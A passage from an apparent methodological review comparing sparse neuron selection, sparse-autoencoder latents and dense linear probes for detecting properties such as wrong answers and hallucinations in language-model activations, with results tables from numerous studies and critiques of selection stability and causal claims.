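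With fewer than a few hundred labels, it is often better to fix the layer, k and penalty in advance than to tune them. The researcher then only has to standardise, rank features and train the probe within each training fold, so one loop of cross-validation is enough. Each figure in the right-hand column of the breast cancer table is a reasonable estimate for someone who had chosen that number of genes beforehand. The settings can come from published work on similar models, from another task with plentiful labels, or from a simple rule such as Fan and Lv's n/log n. The researcher must choose them before seeing any results on her own data. If she tries several settings, she should report all the results, as Boulesteix and Strobl recommend.

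It also helps to choose a probe with little to tune, such as one that weights units by their mean difference, which involves no penalty. *From Behavior to Mechanism* split its 100 prompts in half and estimated a direction on each half. The two mean-difference directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 means identical), while two directions fitted with an L2 penalty had a similarity of only 0.29. The two methods separated the held-out prompts about equally well.

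Labels that a first probe assigns to more examples can be useful for training but not for testing. In a follow-up to the breast cancer study, other researchers had classified patients by a rule based on gene activity instead of by their actual outcomes. When McLachlan and colleagues trained and tested on these classes, the lowest error was 0.14. With the true outcomes, which were available for somewhat fewer patients, it was 0.26.

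## Selected units against all units: the measured comparisons

Several experiments compare ways of choosing units. Far fewer compare a probe on selected units with a dense probe on all the units, and none seems to do so directly with only a few hundred labels.

### Which ranking finds the best few neurons

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues compared several methods of ranking MLP neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used over 100 properties, including parts of speech, programming languages and the occupations of people named in a text. For each property, model and layer, they ranked the neurons with each method, trained a logistic regression on the top one to eight, and measured F1 on test data. The table gives average scores and running times.

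| Ranking | F1, 1 neuron | F1, 3 neurons | F1, 8 neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53 |
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |

The F-statistic ranks units in the same order as correlation, so its row also gives the result for correlation screening. Ranking by raw mean difference did just as well, which suggests that these MLP neurons didn't differ enough in scale for standardising to matter. That may not hold in the residual stream, where a few units have very large activations.

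L1 weights were the worst of the five rankings for a single neuron and the best for eight, as we would expect from a joint fit that avoids choosing neurons that nearly duplicate each other. Exact search was best for two to five neurons, but L1 weights overtook it at six, probably because the search considered only 50 candidates per layer and often ran out of time. Mutual information did slightly worse than correlation for every number of neurons, as expected with a linear classifier, and took about 100 times as long.

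The choice of ranking mattered much less than having one at all. With eight neurons, the best ranking beat the worst by 0.02 in F1, while the worst beat random neurons by 0.13. Even a single random neuron did surprisingly well, with an average F1 of 0.573. A classifier that labels every example positive would get 0.33 if a fifth of the examples were positive. This may be partly because Gurnee and colleagues reported the best layer for each model and property. They also trained probes only on the 1,024 neurons per layer with the largest mean differences, which probably helped the random neurons too.

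Every ranking started from the neurons that passed that filter, so the table doesn't show how the other rankings would have done on all the neurons. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) suggests that filtering does little harm when the aim is to find one good unit. In two Llama models, searching only 512 units that had passed a filter gave the same AUROC, to two decimal places, as searching every unit. Filtering could do more harm when the aim is to find a set of units, because it might remove one that is informative only in combination with others.

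The datasets also had many labels. Those about people had 3,000 to 6,000 texts each, and the one for compound words had 167,959. With only 400 labels, the L1 ranking would depend on 1,024 jointly estimated weights, and its lead of 0.016 over correlation could easily disappear.

### One unit against all of them

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* also trained dense probes, which use all the units, so the two approaches can be compared on the same activations. The best single unit had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.82, and the dense probes had 0.92 to 0.94. Single MLP neurons did somewhat better than single units of the layer output, as we would expect if the nonlinearity makes individual neurons more meaningful. Dense probes did almost equally well on both kinds of unit.

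A single unit is the most extreme selection, and a probe on 50 or 100 units might close most of the gap with a probe on all units. The number needed depends on the property. Gurnee and colleagues needed about 1,024 neurons to detect false statements with 90 per cent accuracy. Word prefixes and suffixes were also difficult for sparse probes, although dense probes detected them fairly well. They suggest that a model doesn't need special neurons for these because the token's initial vector already contains that information.

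### Selected MLP neurons against the residual stream

Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, report one of the clearest advantages for a small set of units. They trained probes to detect mistakes by language models that can call external tools, such as search engines. In one test on Qwen3-4B, probes predicted whether a request needed a tool. A probe with 151 MLP neurons as inputs had an AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.880 for a dense probe on the residual stream of every layer, which had 94,720 inputs.

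In a second test, the probe had to detect tool calls with wrong arguments, such as the wrong date in a calendar search. A probe on 330 neurons scored 0.886, and a dense probe on 92,160 inputs scored 0.869. In a third test, on calls made when no available tool applied, the selected neurons scored 0.994 and the dense probe scored 0.978.

One side read MLP neurons and the other read the residual stream, so the better score could come from the kind of unit rather than the number of inputs. The dense probes with over 90,000 inputs may also have been weak baselines. In Srey and colleagues' tests of predicting wrong answers, a probe on the concatenated activations of all layers did slightly worse than a probe on the last layer alone.

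Ke and colleagues also tested whether their choice of neurons mattered. They kept the neurons that wrote the most to the residual stream, averaged over failed runs or over correct ones, and then used an L1 penalty to select among them. The same number of random neurons from the same layers worked almost as well. The selected neurons were ahead by at most 0.011 AUROC when there were thousands of them, and had no advantage when there were a few dozen. A small set was enough for some tasks, but apparently many different small sets would have worked.

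A fairer test of list size shortens the list but keeps the same kind of unit and L1 penalty. The table shows AUROC for the full list of 11,000 to 19,000 neurons and for a short list of 34 to 55.

| Mistake | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a tool when none applies | 0.994 → 0.996 | 0.996 → 0.981 | 0.908 → 0.966 |
| Not calling a tool when one is needed | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.895 → 0.972 | 0.927 → 0.811 |
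| Calling a tool with wrong arguments | 0.886 → 0.780 | 0.856 → 0.809 | 0.868 → 0.765 |

For the first two mistakes, the short list sometimes did better and sometimes worse. The drop for Gemma may be partly noise, because Gemma failed to call a needed tool on over 90 per cent of such prompts, which probably left few correct cases to test on. For wrong arguments, the short list did worse in all three models, probably because the signal is spread over more neurons. The first two tasks were easier than they would be in practice, because Ke and colleagues kept only prompts where all eight sampled replies were right or all eight were wrong.

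*NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) compared two probes with the same number of inputs. Both predicted whether a model's answer would be false from activations at the last token of the prompt. One probe used the residual stream of the last layer, which has 4,096 units in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B. The other used as many MLP neurons, chosen from all layers by a mean difference scaled by how strongly each neuron writes to the residual stream.

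The neurons were chosen with 8,000 labelled examples from one dataset of facts, and probes on those neurons were then trained and tested on two other datasets without choosing again. This design is sensible when labels are scarce for the target task but plentiful for a related one, since the scarce labels are needed only to set the probe's weights. It also rules out selection bias on the target task.

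TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, provided about 800 labelled answers per model. Linear probes had AUROCs of 0.737 on the selected neurons and 0.711 on the residual stream for Mistral, 0.671 and 0.682 for Qwen, and 0.744 and 0.736 for Llama. These differences are too small to mean much, because scores varied between folds with a standard deviation of 0.014 to 0.038. On TriviaQA, with nearly 10,000 training labels, probes on the selected neurons scored 0.019 to 0.040 higher than probes on the residual stream.

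But random neurons would probably have done as well at that size. On the dataset used for selection, sets of several thousand random neurons from all layers scored slightly higher than the selected ones in all three models, and both kinds of set beat the last layer's residual stream. The advantage on TriviaQA may therefore come from reading neurons across many layers rather than from selecting particular neurons. The last layer also wasn't the best choice for the residual stream. When Derogar Odolou and colleagues used a better layer, with small neural networks as probes, the neurons' lead on TriviaQA shrank to at most 0.010.

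Selection did matter when very few neurons were used. The experiment compared the top 4 to 256 neurons with 250 random sets drawn from the same layers. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average at every size, by the widest margin with the fewest neurons. Sixteen selected neurons were enough to beat the linear probe on the last layer's residual stream, and scores peaked at 256 or 512 neurons. On TruthfulQA, selection helped up to 64 neurons for Mistral and 128 for Llama, but it did not help for Qwen.

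Neither study shows whether a researcher with a few hundred labels should select some of the units or train an L2-penalised probe on all of them. A direct test would use the same units and labels for both probes, repeat the selection inside each training fold, and vary the number of labels from perhaps 20 to 1,000. No published work on language models appears to include such a test. The closest evidence is from gene studies, where Ambroise and McLachlan found that selection barely improved a support vector machine's accuracy.

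### Sparse autoencoder latents as the units

If the residual stream has no natural axes, a researcher can try to learn some. A sparse autoencoder computes each of its latents as

z = f(w·x + b),

where x is the full activation vector, w and b are learned, and f sets values below a threshold to zero. Training rewards the SAE for reconstructing x from as few active latents as possible, and it requires no labels. The hope is that a latent will correspond to one recognisable concept. The signal for a property would then lie in a few latents even if it was spread over thousands of raw units, and selection would have something to find.

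In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on selected SAE latents with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They used Gemma-2-9B and SAEs with roughly 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents. For each task they ranked the latents by mean difference, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. The ordinary probes, trained directly on the activations at the same token, were logistic regression with an L2 penalty, PCA followed by logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

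For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best validation AUROC and tested it once. They did this with and without SAE probes among the candidates, and measured the difference in test AUROC. Comparing the best SAE probe with the best ordinary probe on the test data would have favoured whichever group had more versions to try.

With 1,024 training examples, or as many as the dataset had, the researcher would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain at any of 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024, or when the share of positive examples varied from 5 to 95 per cent. When some training labels were flipped at random, a single SAE probe did worse on average than logistic regression in a direct comparison. The main results also held for Llama-3.1-8B.

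The toolkit method is less informative with very few examples. With three or fewer, the researcher has to judge each method on the data it was trained on, and with up to 12, each validation fold has only two examples. Most methods get perfect validation scores at these sizes, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAE probes. The small-sample results therefore show that picking SAE probes more often didn't help on average, but they don't show that validation could identify the tasks where selected latents were better.

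Among the ordinary probes, L2 logistic regression most often had the highest test AUROC, at least with plentiful labels. SAE probes improved steadily on almost every task as the number of latents rose from 1 to 512, so the useful information was evidently not confined to a handful of latents.

This evidence bears only indirectly on selecting raw units. A probe on 16 latents still uses every unit, because each latent is a weighted sum of all of them. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, so choosing latents is closer to choosing among ready-made probes than to discarding units. An SAE also loses information when it sets most latents to zero, so probes on its latents could do badly even if selection helped. Still, latents should be a more favourable set to select from than the raw units of the residual stream, since training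 pushes them towards separate concepts. The lack of any gain is therefore mild evidence against selecting raw residual-stream units.

The difference may be smaller for MLP neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used the same 113 tasks to compare neurons with learned dictionaries, including transcoders, which are trained to imitate an MLP's output. According to its subtitle, many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

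### New kinds of text and wrong labels

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested probes on eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance in language. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. A probe on few units depends heavily on how each unit behaves on new text. In a task that required detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

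A language model then ranked eight selected latents by relevance, and the least relevant were removed. Cutting the list from eight latents to one raised AUROC on the new kind of text by 0.024 for the "living room" task and by 0.052 for a question-answering task. The probe needed all eight to recognise politicians, the third task. The improvements were small compared with the losses caused by the change of text.

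Selected latents did have an advantage where labels were wrong. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with the original labels on 25 per cent of 1,000 sentences from a standard grammar dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the original labels and tested them against the majority votes. A single latent, a probe on 128 latents and ordinary logistic regression all had about the same overall accuracy, but on the disputed sentences the single latent did best and logistic regression worst. If the overall scores were equal, the single latent must have done worse on the undisputed sentences. A very small probe seems less able to reproduce labelling errors, but it also learns less from the correct labels.

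### A more favourable result from OpenAI

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found that SAE probes beat dense probes on the last token's raw activations in most cases, except for sentiment with few labels. They used a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with about 512,000 latents, and tested probes for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. For the SAE probes, they took each latent's highest activation over all tokens (max-pooling), then kept the 1,000 latents with the largest mean differences.

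The number of latents made little difference. About 1,000 was roughly the best choice at every training size, and for harassment, ten were competitive when the most labels were available.

However, the SAE probe used every token, while the dense probe used only the last one. SAE probes restricted to the last token did substantially worse than max-pooled ones, so much of the gain came from pooling. On sentiment, though, the last-token SAE probe did better, probably because the last token already summarises the review. Max-pooling raw activations made the dense probe worse, presumably because a single raw unit's maximum across tokens has little meaning.

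Kantamneni and colleagues tested an attention probe on raw activations, which learns how much weight to give each token and applies a linear probe to the weighted average. On a random subset of their datasets, last-token SAE probes beat the ordinary probes in 2.2 per cent of cases. Max-pooling the SAE activations across tokens raised this to 19.6 per cent, but adding the attention probe to the ordinary probes lowered it to 8.7 per cent. Tillman and Mossing didn't include an attention probe on raw activations, so their result may reflect the same difference in pooling.

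They also report that in two of four tests on a different language or format, SAE probes did worse than last-token dense probes that had performed equally well on the original kind of data. When labels were scarce, the most efficient method was to add a question about the property after the text and train a dense probe on the last token of the prompt. This requires extra computation for every text but no feature selection.

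Jørgensen and Hansen also defend SAEs and use labelled data to choose latents, but their experiments concern steering a model's output, not probe accuracy.

### One to ten positive examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim studied the scarcest case, with one to ten positives and many negatives. Their main finding is that the extra negatives help. Averaged over the five best probes, training with all the negatives instead of equal numbers of positives and negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonest answers. The share of positives caught at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate rose by 0.093 for spam and 0.034 for dishonest answers. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gains were 0.000 for spam and 0.007 for dishonest answers.

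Extra negatives help because they reduce the error in each unit's estimated mean difference between the classes. With five examples of each class, the estimate has a variance of σ²(1/5 + 1/5) = 0.4σ², where σ is the unit's standard deviation within a class. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, the variance is about 0.2σ², so the typical error falls by about 30 per cent. More negatives cannot reduce it much further, because the remaining error comes from the five positives. With 100 positives, the errors are already small enough that a similar reduction matters less.

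The benefit didn't clearly carry over to other data. On spam text messages, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the probes trained on email spam by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam they caught at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate by 0.031.

One of the probes used an L1 penalty and the 1,024 SAE latents with the largest mean differences. Others were dense probes with an L2 penalty, attention probes, and centroid probes, which compare a text's activation vector with the average vector of each class. The gains reported above are averages over the best-scoring probes, so they don't show whether selecting latents was better than using all the raw units.

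Selection may not achieve much with a single positive example. In the SAE for Gemma-2-9B, about 408 latents are active on a typical token. If the probe reads only the last token of one spam message, at most about 400 latents can be selected for being active on spam. The other 600 or so places on the list go to latents that are active on ordinary email and happened to be inactive on that message.

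The types of probe responded differently to artificial positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim had a language model write extra spam messages based on the real ones. Adding one artificial message per real one raised AUROC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. With 10 or 20 times as many positives, the SAE probes kept improving, the dense linear probes levelled off and the centroid probes became much worse. The artificial messages were often similar to one another, which may have pulled the centroid towards their shared style.

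## Whether the selected units are the ones that matter

When ten selected units predict wrong answers well on test data, other units might predict them just as well or better. The network also might not use the selected ten when it answers, so good test accuracy isn't enough to conclude that they produce the wrong answers.

Suppose a unit responds to questions about obscure subjects. The model makes more mistakes on these questions, so the unit's activation helps predict which answers will be wrong. But dozens of other units may also respond to obscurity, and the model might give the same answers if this one were fixed at zero. A researcher has to compare the unit with others before claiming that it is special, and has to change its activation and check the effect on the output before claiming that the network uses it.

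### Good classifiers on poor rankings

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) trained a linear classifier on all the neurons of a network and ranked them by their weights. To check the ranking, it masked all but the top neurons, or all but the bottom ones, in the same classifier. The classifier did distinctly better with the top neurons than with the bottom ones, and the paper took this as evidence that the ranking was correct.

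Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, objected that this kind of test does not separate the quality of the ranking from that of the classifier. Accuracy can be high with poorly chosen units if the classifier is strong, or low with well-chosen units if it is weak.

Antverg and Belinkov separated the effect of the ranking from that of the classifier, using a multilingual version of BERT with 768 units per layer. The labels were grammatical properties such as tense and gender, in 156 combinations of language, property and layer. They ranked units in three ways: by the weights of a linear classifier, by greedily adding units to a classifier that assumes normally distributed activations, and by differences in mean activation between labels. They then tried both classifiers with each ranking, with each ranking reversed, and with units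 in random order.

In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat random order, and random order beat every reversed ranking. In the rest, the classifier could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier did better with random units, or even the worst-ranked ones, than the linear classifier did with its own top-ranked units. In other cases, few of the informative units had normally distributed activations, so the Gaussian classifier failed, and even a linear classifier using a reversed ranking beat it.

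A fair comparison of rankings therefore uses the same classifier for all of them. In that comparison, the linear classifier did better with short lists of units from the Gaussian method than with short lists from its own ranking, which was better only for longer lists. Weights fitted jointly to 768 units do not necessarily identify the ten best units.

Gurnee and colleagues present exact search as a solution because it avoids ranking error by finding a subset that is provably the best for a given classifier. But a different subset could perform within a fraction of a percentage point of the best one, so proving that a subset is optimal doesn't show that its units are the only ones that work about as well.

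### Control tasks

A probe can also do well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that predict each word's part of speech from ELMo, an older language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

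In a control task, memorising words helps the probe on the test set because the same words appear there with the same tags, whereas in a permutation test nothing the probe memorises helps on the test set.

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe got 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word. Antverg and Belinkov found that their Gaussian classifier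 was less selective than the linear one beyond a certain number of units, which explains some of its success with bad rankings.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for not resembling language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one control tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy drops substantially when the probe uses activations from an untrained network, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Despite these criticisms, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

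In a control task for a probe that detects wrong answers, the researcher would have to give random labels to something that recurs across questions, such as the topic. A probe on ten units has little capacity to memorise, which Gurnee and colleagues count as an advantage of sparse probes. However, choosing the ten units from thousands adds capacity, so the researcher should also repeat the selection using the random labels.

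A probe's score on a trained network is evidence that the network learned something only to the extent that it exceeds the score on an untrained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained a sentiment probe on a BERT model with random weights, using 300 film-review sentences, and the probe still did better than chance. This is possible because a network with random weights preserves traces of the input words, and some words are enough to reveal the sentiment.

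### The case for hallucination neurons

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the strongest claims for a small set of units. It reports that fewer than 0.1 per cent of a model's MLP neurons can predict whether the model will hallucinate, or give a plausible but false answer. It calls these H-Neurons.

They sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without refusing to answer. GPT-4o marked the tokens that contained the answer itself. For each neuron j and token, they computed

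contribution = ‖output of neuron j‖ / ‖output of the whole MLP layer‖,

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. They averaged this over the answer tokens and separately over the other tokens, which gave two vectors per response. Only the answer-token vectors of false answers got the label 1. All the others got 0, so that the classifier would not pick neurons that respond to answers in general or to false responses as a whole.

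They then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty and kept the neurons with positive weights. They chose the penalty strength that maximised the sum of the classifier's held-out accuracy and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The choice of neurons therefore depended partly on how the model behaved without them.

The table shows the percentage of responses classified correctly, first with random neurons and then with the same number of selected ones. The test sets had equal numbers of true and false responses, and the classifiers trained only on TriviaQA.

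| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ (biomedicine) | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 61.7 → 78.4 | 59.4 → 75.5 | 80.9 → 91.1 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 61.1 → 81.0 | 52.8 → 69.5 | 57.4 → 86.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.0 → 76.9 | 56.0 → 71.0 | 56.9 → 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 → 83.6 | 61.8 → 72.0 | 58.2 → 95.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1 → 70.1 | 52.9 → 66.0 | 50.6 → 43.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4 → 82.7 | 66.9 → 74.3 | 69.6 → 96.7 |

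The selected neurons beat random ones by 14 to 20 percentage points on TriviaQA, and also did better on biomedical questions. The last column is for questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine, where any confident answer is a hallucination. Gao and colleagues write that the selected neurons beat random ones in every model and setting, but for Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, the selected neurons did worse than guessing. A badly placed cut-off can't explain this by itself, because accuracy below 50 per cent on a balanced test means the classifier flagged acceptable replies more often than hallucinated ones. The selected set for this model also had only about nine neurons.

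Comparing selected neurons with random ones is a fair test of whether selection helps, but a weak test of whether the selected neurons are special. Nine selected neurons can easily beat nine random ones even if thousands of other sets of nine would do just as well.

Gao and colleagues also applied the classifiers to the six base models, which had not been instruction-tuned, and the AUROC was well above 0.5 for all of them. They conclude that H-Neurons arise during pre-training. The result shows that base models already contain some signal of error, but classifiers using many other neurons might have transferred too.

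### Five diagnostics

Cavus and colleagues re-examined the claim with five diagnostics. They fitted a separate L1 probe on each of three datasets: TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open (questions from web searches). On Gemma 3 4B, the probes kept 9, 8 and 4 of the 348,160 neurons and had AUROCs of 0.811, 0.974 and 0.628, respectively. A second run on NQ-Open gave 0.702, so at least the NQ-Open figure is rather unstable.

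Prediction with very few neurons therefore replicated. Cavus and colleagues also report that their results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare their AUROC minus 0.5 with Gao and colleagues' gain in accuracy over random neurons, a different quantity. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they also counted refusals as wrong answers, and refusals may be easier to detect than false answers.

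The table gives the results of the three diagnostics that use one dataset at a time. (Those for TriviaQA come from a repeat run that kept ten neurons.)

| Diagnostic | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected one | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 | over 30% |
| Average overlap between bootstrap fits | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 | below 0.7 |
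| Selected neurons also at the top of an L2 ranking | 10% | 25% | 0% | below 50% |

The first diagnostic is whether the selected neurons have possible substitutes. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the Lasso left out, and the Lasso's choice among correlated neurons is partly arbitrary. But a correlation of 0.7 is not very high. Suppose a selected neuron has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79 if activations are normal. A second neuron that is related to the label only through the first would have an AUROC of 0.70 if the two neurons' correlation were 0.7, and 0.78 if it were 0.97, the highest that Cavus and colleagues found. It would also help to have a baseline for how many randomly chosen neurons have another neuron this correlated with them. A more direct test would be to delete the selected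 neurons, refit the probe and measure how far the AUROC falls. Gurnee and colleagues recommend repeated pruning of this kind for finding important neurons that a sparse probe skips because they are redundant.

For the second diagnostic, Cavus and colleagues refitted the probe on five bootstrap samples, each drawn from the training examples with replacement. They measured the overlap between two selected sets A and B by the Jaccard index,

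J = (number of neurons in both sets) / (number in either set).

For two sets of ten neurons, an overlap of 0.47 means they share about six. This is far more than chance, since two random sets of ten would share at least one neuron in only about 1 of 3,500 tries. Still, about four of the ten neurons change from sample to sample.

Five resamples are too few to estimate a single neuron's selection rate precisely, because the rate can only be a multiple of 20 per cent. Stability selection typically uses about 100. A bootstrap sample also contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples, so some of the instability comes from having less data. The threshold of 0.7 is strict for short lists, because replacing one neuron in a list of four lowers the index to 0.6. Swapping a neuron for a near-copy also lowers the index as much as swapping it for an unrelated neuron, although only the second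 swap would suggest that the signal itself is unstable.

The third diagnostic refits the probe with an L2 penalty, ranks the neurons by absolute weight, and checks how many of the L1-selected neurons appear in a top list of the same length. We would expect low agreement when neurons are correlated. If the L2 penalty spreads a total weight of 0.5 across ten near-copies, each gets about 0.05, and an unrelated neuron with a weight of 0.06 ranks above all of them. Disagreement therefore shows that the choice of penalty affects which neurons look important, but it doesn't show which list is better.

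The fourth diagnostic changes the neurons' activations, and its results appear with the other interventions below. The fifth compares the neurons selected on different datasets. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, so no neuron appeared in all three sets. If each probe selected neurons at random from 348,160, the probability of four shared neurons would be about 2 in 10¹⁷. Random selection is a weak baseline, however, because some neurons vary much more than others and an L1 probe may favour them whatever the label. Probes for an unrelated label, such as the topic of the question, would provide a better baseline.

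Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are rules of thumb and that they tested only two closely related models. Even so, the evidence that the selected set is not unique is fairly strong, because diagnostics with different weaknesses support the same conclusion. Other studies also support it. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) selected neurons by a similar method in five models and six domains, and found an average overlap of 0.467 between refits with different random seeds.

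### Evidence from changing the units

Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, believe misleading text, abandon correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons control a general tendency to comply. But they report results only for the selected neurons, so scaling other neurons might have had similar effects. None of the four tests measured ordinary factual errors.

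Cavus and colleagues measured factual accuracy. On TriviaQA, Gemma 3 4B answered 49.6 per cent of questions correctly with no neurons suppressed, 47.2 per cent with the selected neurons set to zero, and 48.2 per cent with random neurons from the same layers set to zero. They report a p-value below 0.001, but for the difference between suppression and no suppression. The relevant difference, between selected and random neurons, is one percentage point, or five questions in 500. On BioASQ, suppressing the selected neurons in MedGemma (a medical version of the same model) lowered accuracy from 48.6 to 47.7 per cent. Suppressing random neurons raised it to 50.4 per cent, a larger change in the opposite direction.

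Accuracy also fell in both cases, although suppressing neurons that cause false answers should raise it. One possible reason is that Cavus and colleagues also kept negatively weighted neurons, which are more active on correct answers.

Vaddi and Vaddi found no significant effect when they set the selected neurons to zero in three models. The rate of false answers changed by about 0.2 percentage points. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied medical questions in 16 combinations of model and dataset. They could not reliably control false answers through the neurons most associated with those answers.

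*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several pathways in a network may each be sufficient for the same behaviour, so removing a neuron may change little even if the network uses it. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron for French text in a model with 70 million parameters, and setting it to zero raised the model's loss on French by 8 per cent on average. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters and over 40 times as many neurons, removing a neuron for French text raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent.

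Setting activations to zero may also be the wrong change. In one of Antverg and Belinkov's tests, zeroing 50 neurons chosen for grammatical gender in Spanish had almost no effect. Shifting the same 50 towards their averages for the other gender made the model predict the same word in the wrong gender 37 per cent of the time. The mean-difference ranking was usually the most effective of the three for choosing which neurons to shift, although it was usually the worst for prediction. The comparison somewhat favours this ranking, because the shift is proportional to the mean difference, so the ranking selects the neurons that the shift changes most. Still, a ranking that is good for prediction is not always the best guide to which neurons the network uses.

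### Interchangeable units can still detect errors

Someone who only wants to detect wrong answers doesn't need unique or causal units. If many neurons carry the same signal, a probe needs only some of them. Cavus and colleagues' transfer tests support this. The probe trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, even though the probes for those two datasets had no neurons in common. The TriviaQA probe reached 0.868 on BioASQ and 0.721 on NQ-Open, where it did slightly better than the probe trained on NQ-Open.

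In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found the same combination of good prediction and unstable selection. They tested three models on true and false answers from existing datasets. A probe on 200 units, about 5 per cent of the hidden state, chosen with an L1 penalty, kept 98.3 per cent of the dense probe's AUROC. But only four of the top 20 units were shared across the cross-validation folds, even though the datasets had between about 4,000 and 20,000 examples. With a few hundred labels, the selected units would probably vary even more.

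If units are interchangeable, careful selection should matter less as the probe uses more of them. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons in one layer by their individual AUROCs. The top neurons beat random ones mainly when the probe used fewer than about 50, and by about 300 there was no difference. In all four models, probes on 500 random neurons beat probes on the whole layer. In BioMistral-7B, for example, the AUROC was 0.807 with the random neurons and 0.769 with the whole layer. Random selection doesn't use the labels, so selection bias can't explain this. Using fewer units evidently helped here even without careful selection, though a stronger L2 penalty on the whole layer might have helped as much.

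A useful detector must work on the data it will be used on. Vaddi and Vaddi's probes had an average AUROC of 0.783 within a domain but 0.563 in a different one, and some did much worse than guessing. In one model, a probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements. Several of their tasks have only a few possible answers, so a probe may partly detect which answer the model gave. If "yes" is usually wrong in one dataset and usually right in another, such a probe would rank the new answers in the wrong order. Anyone who moves a detector to a new domain therefore needs some labels from that domain to test it.
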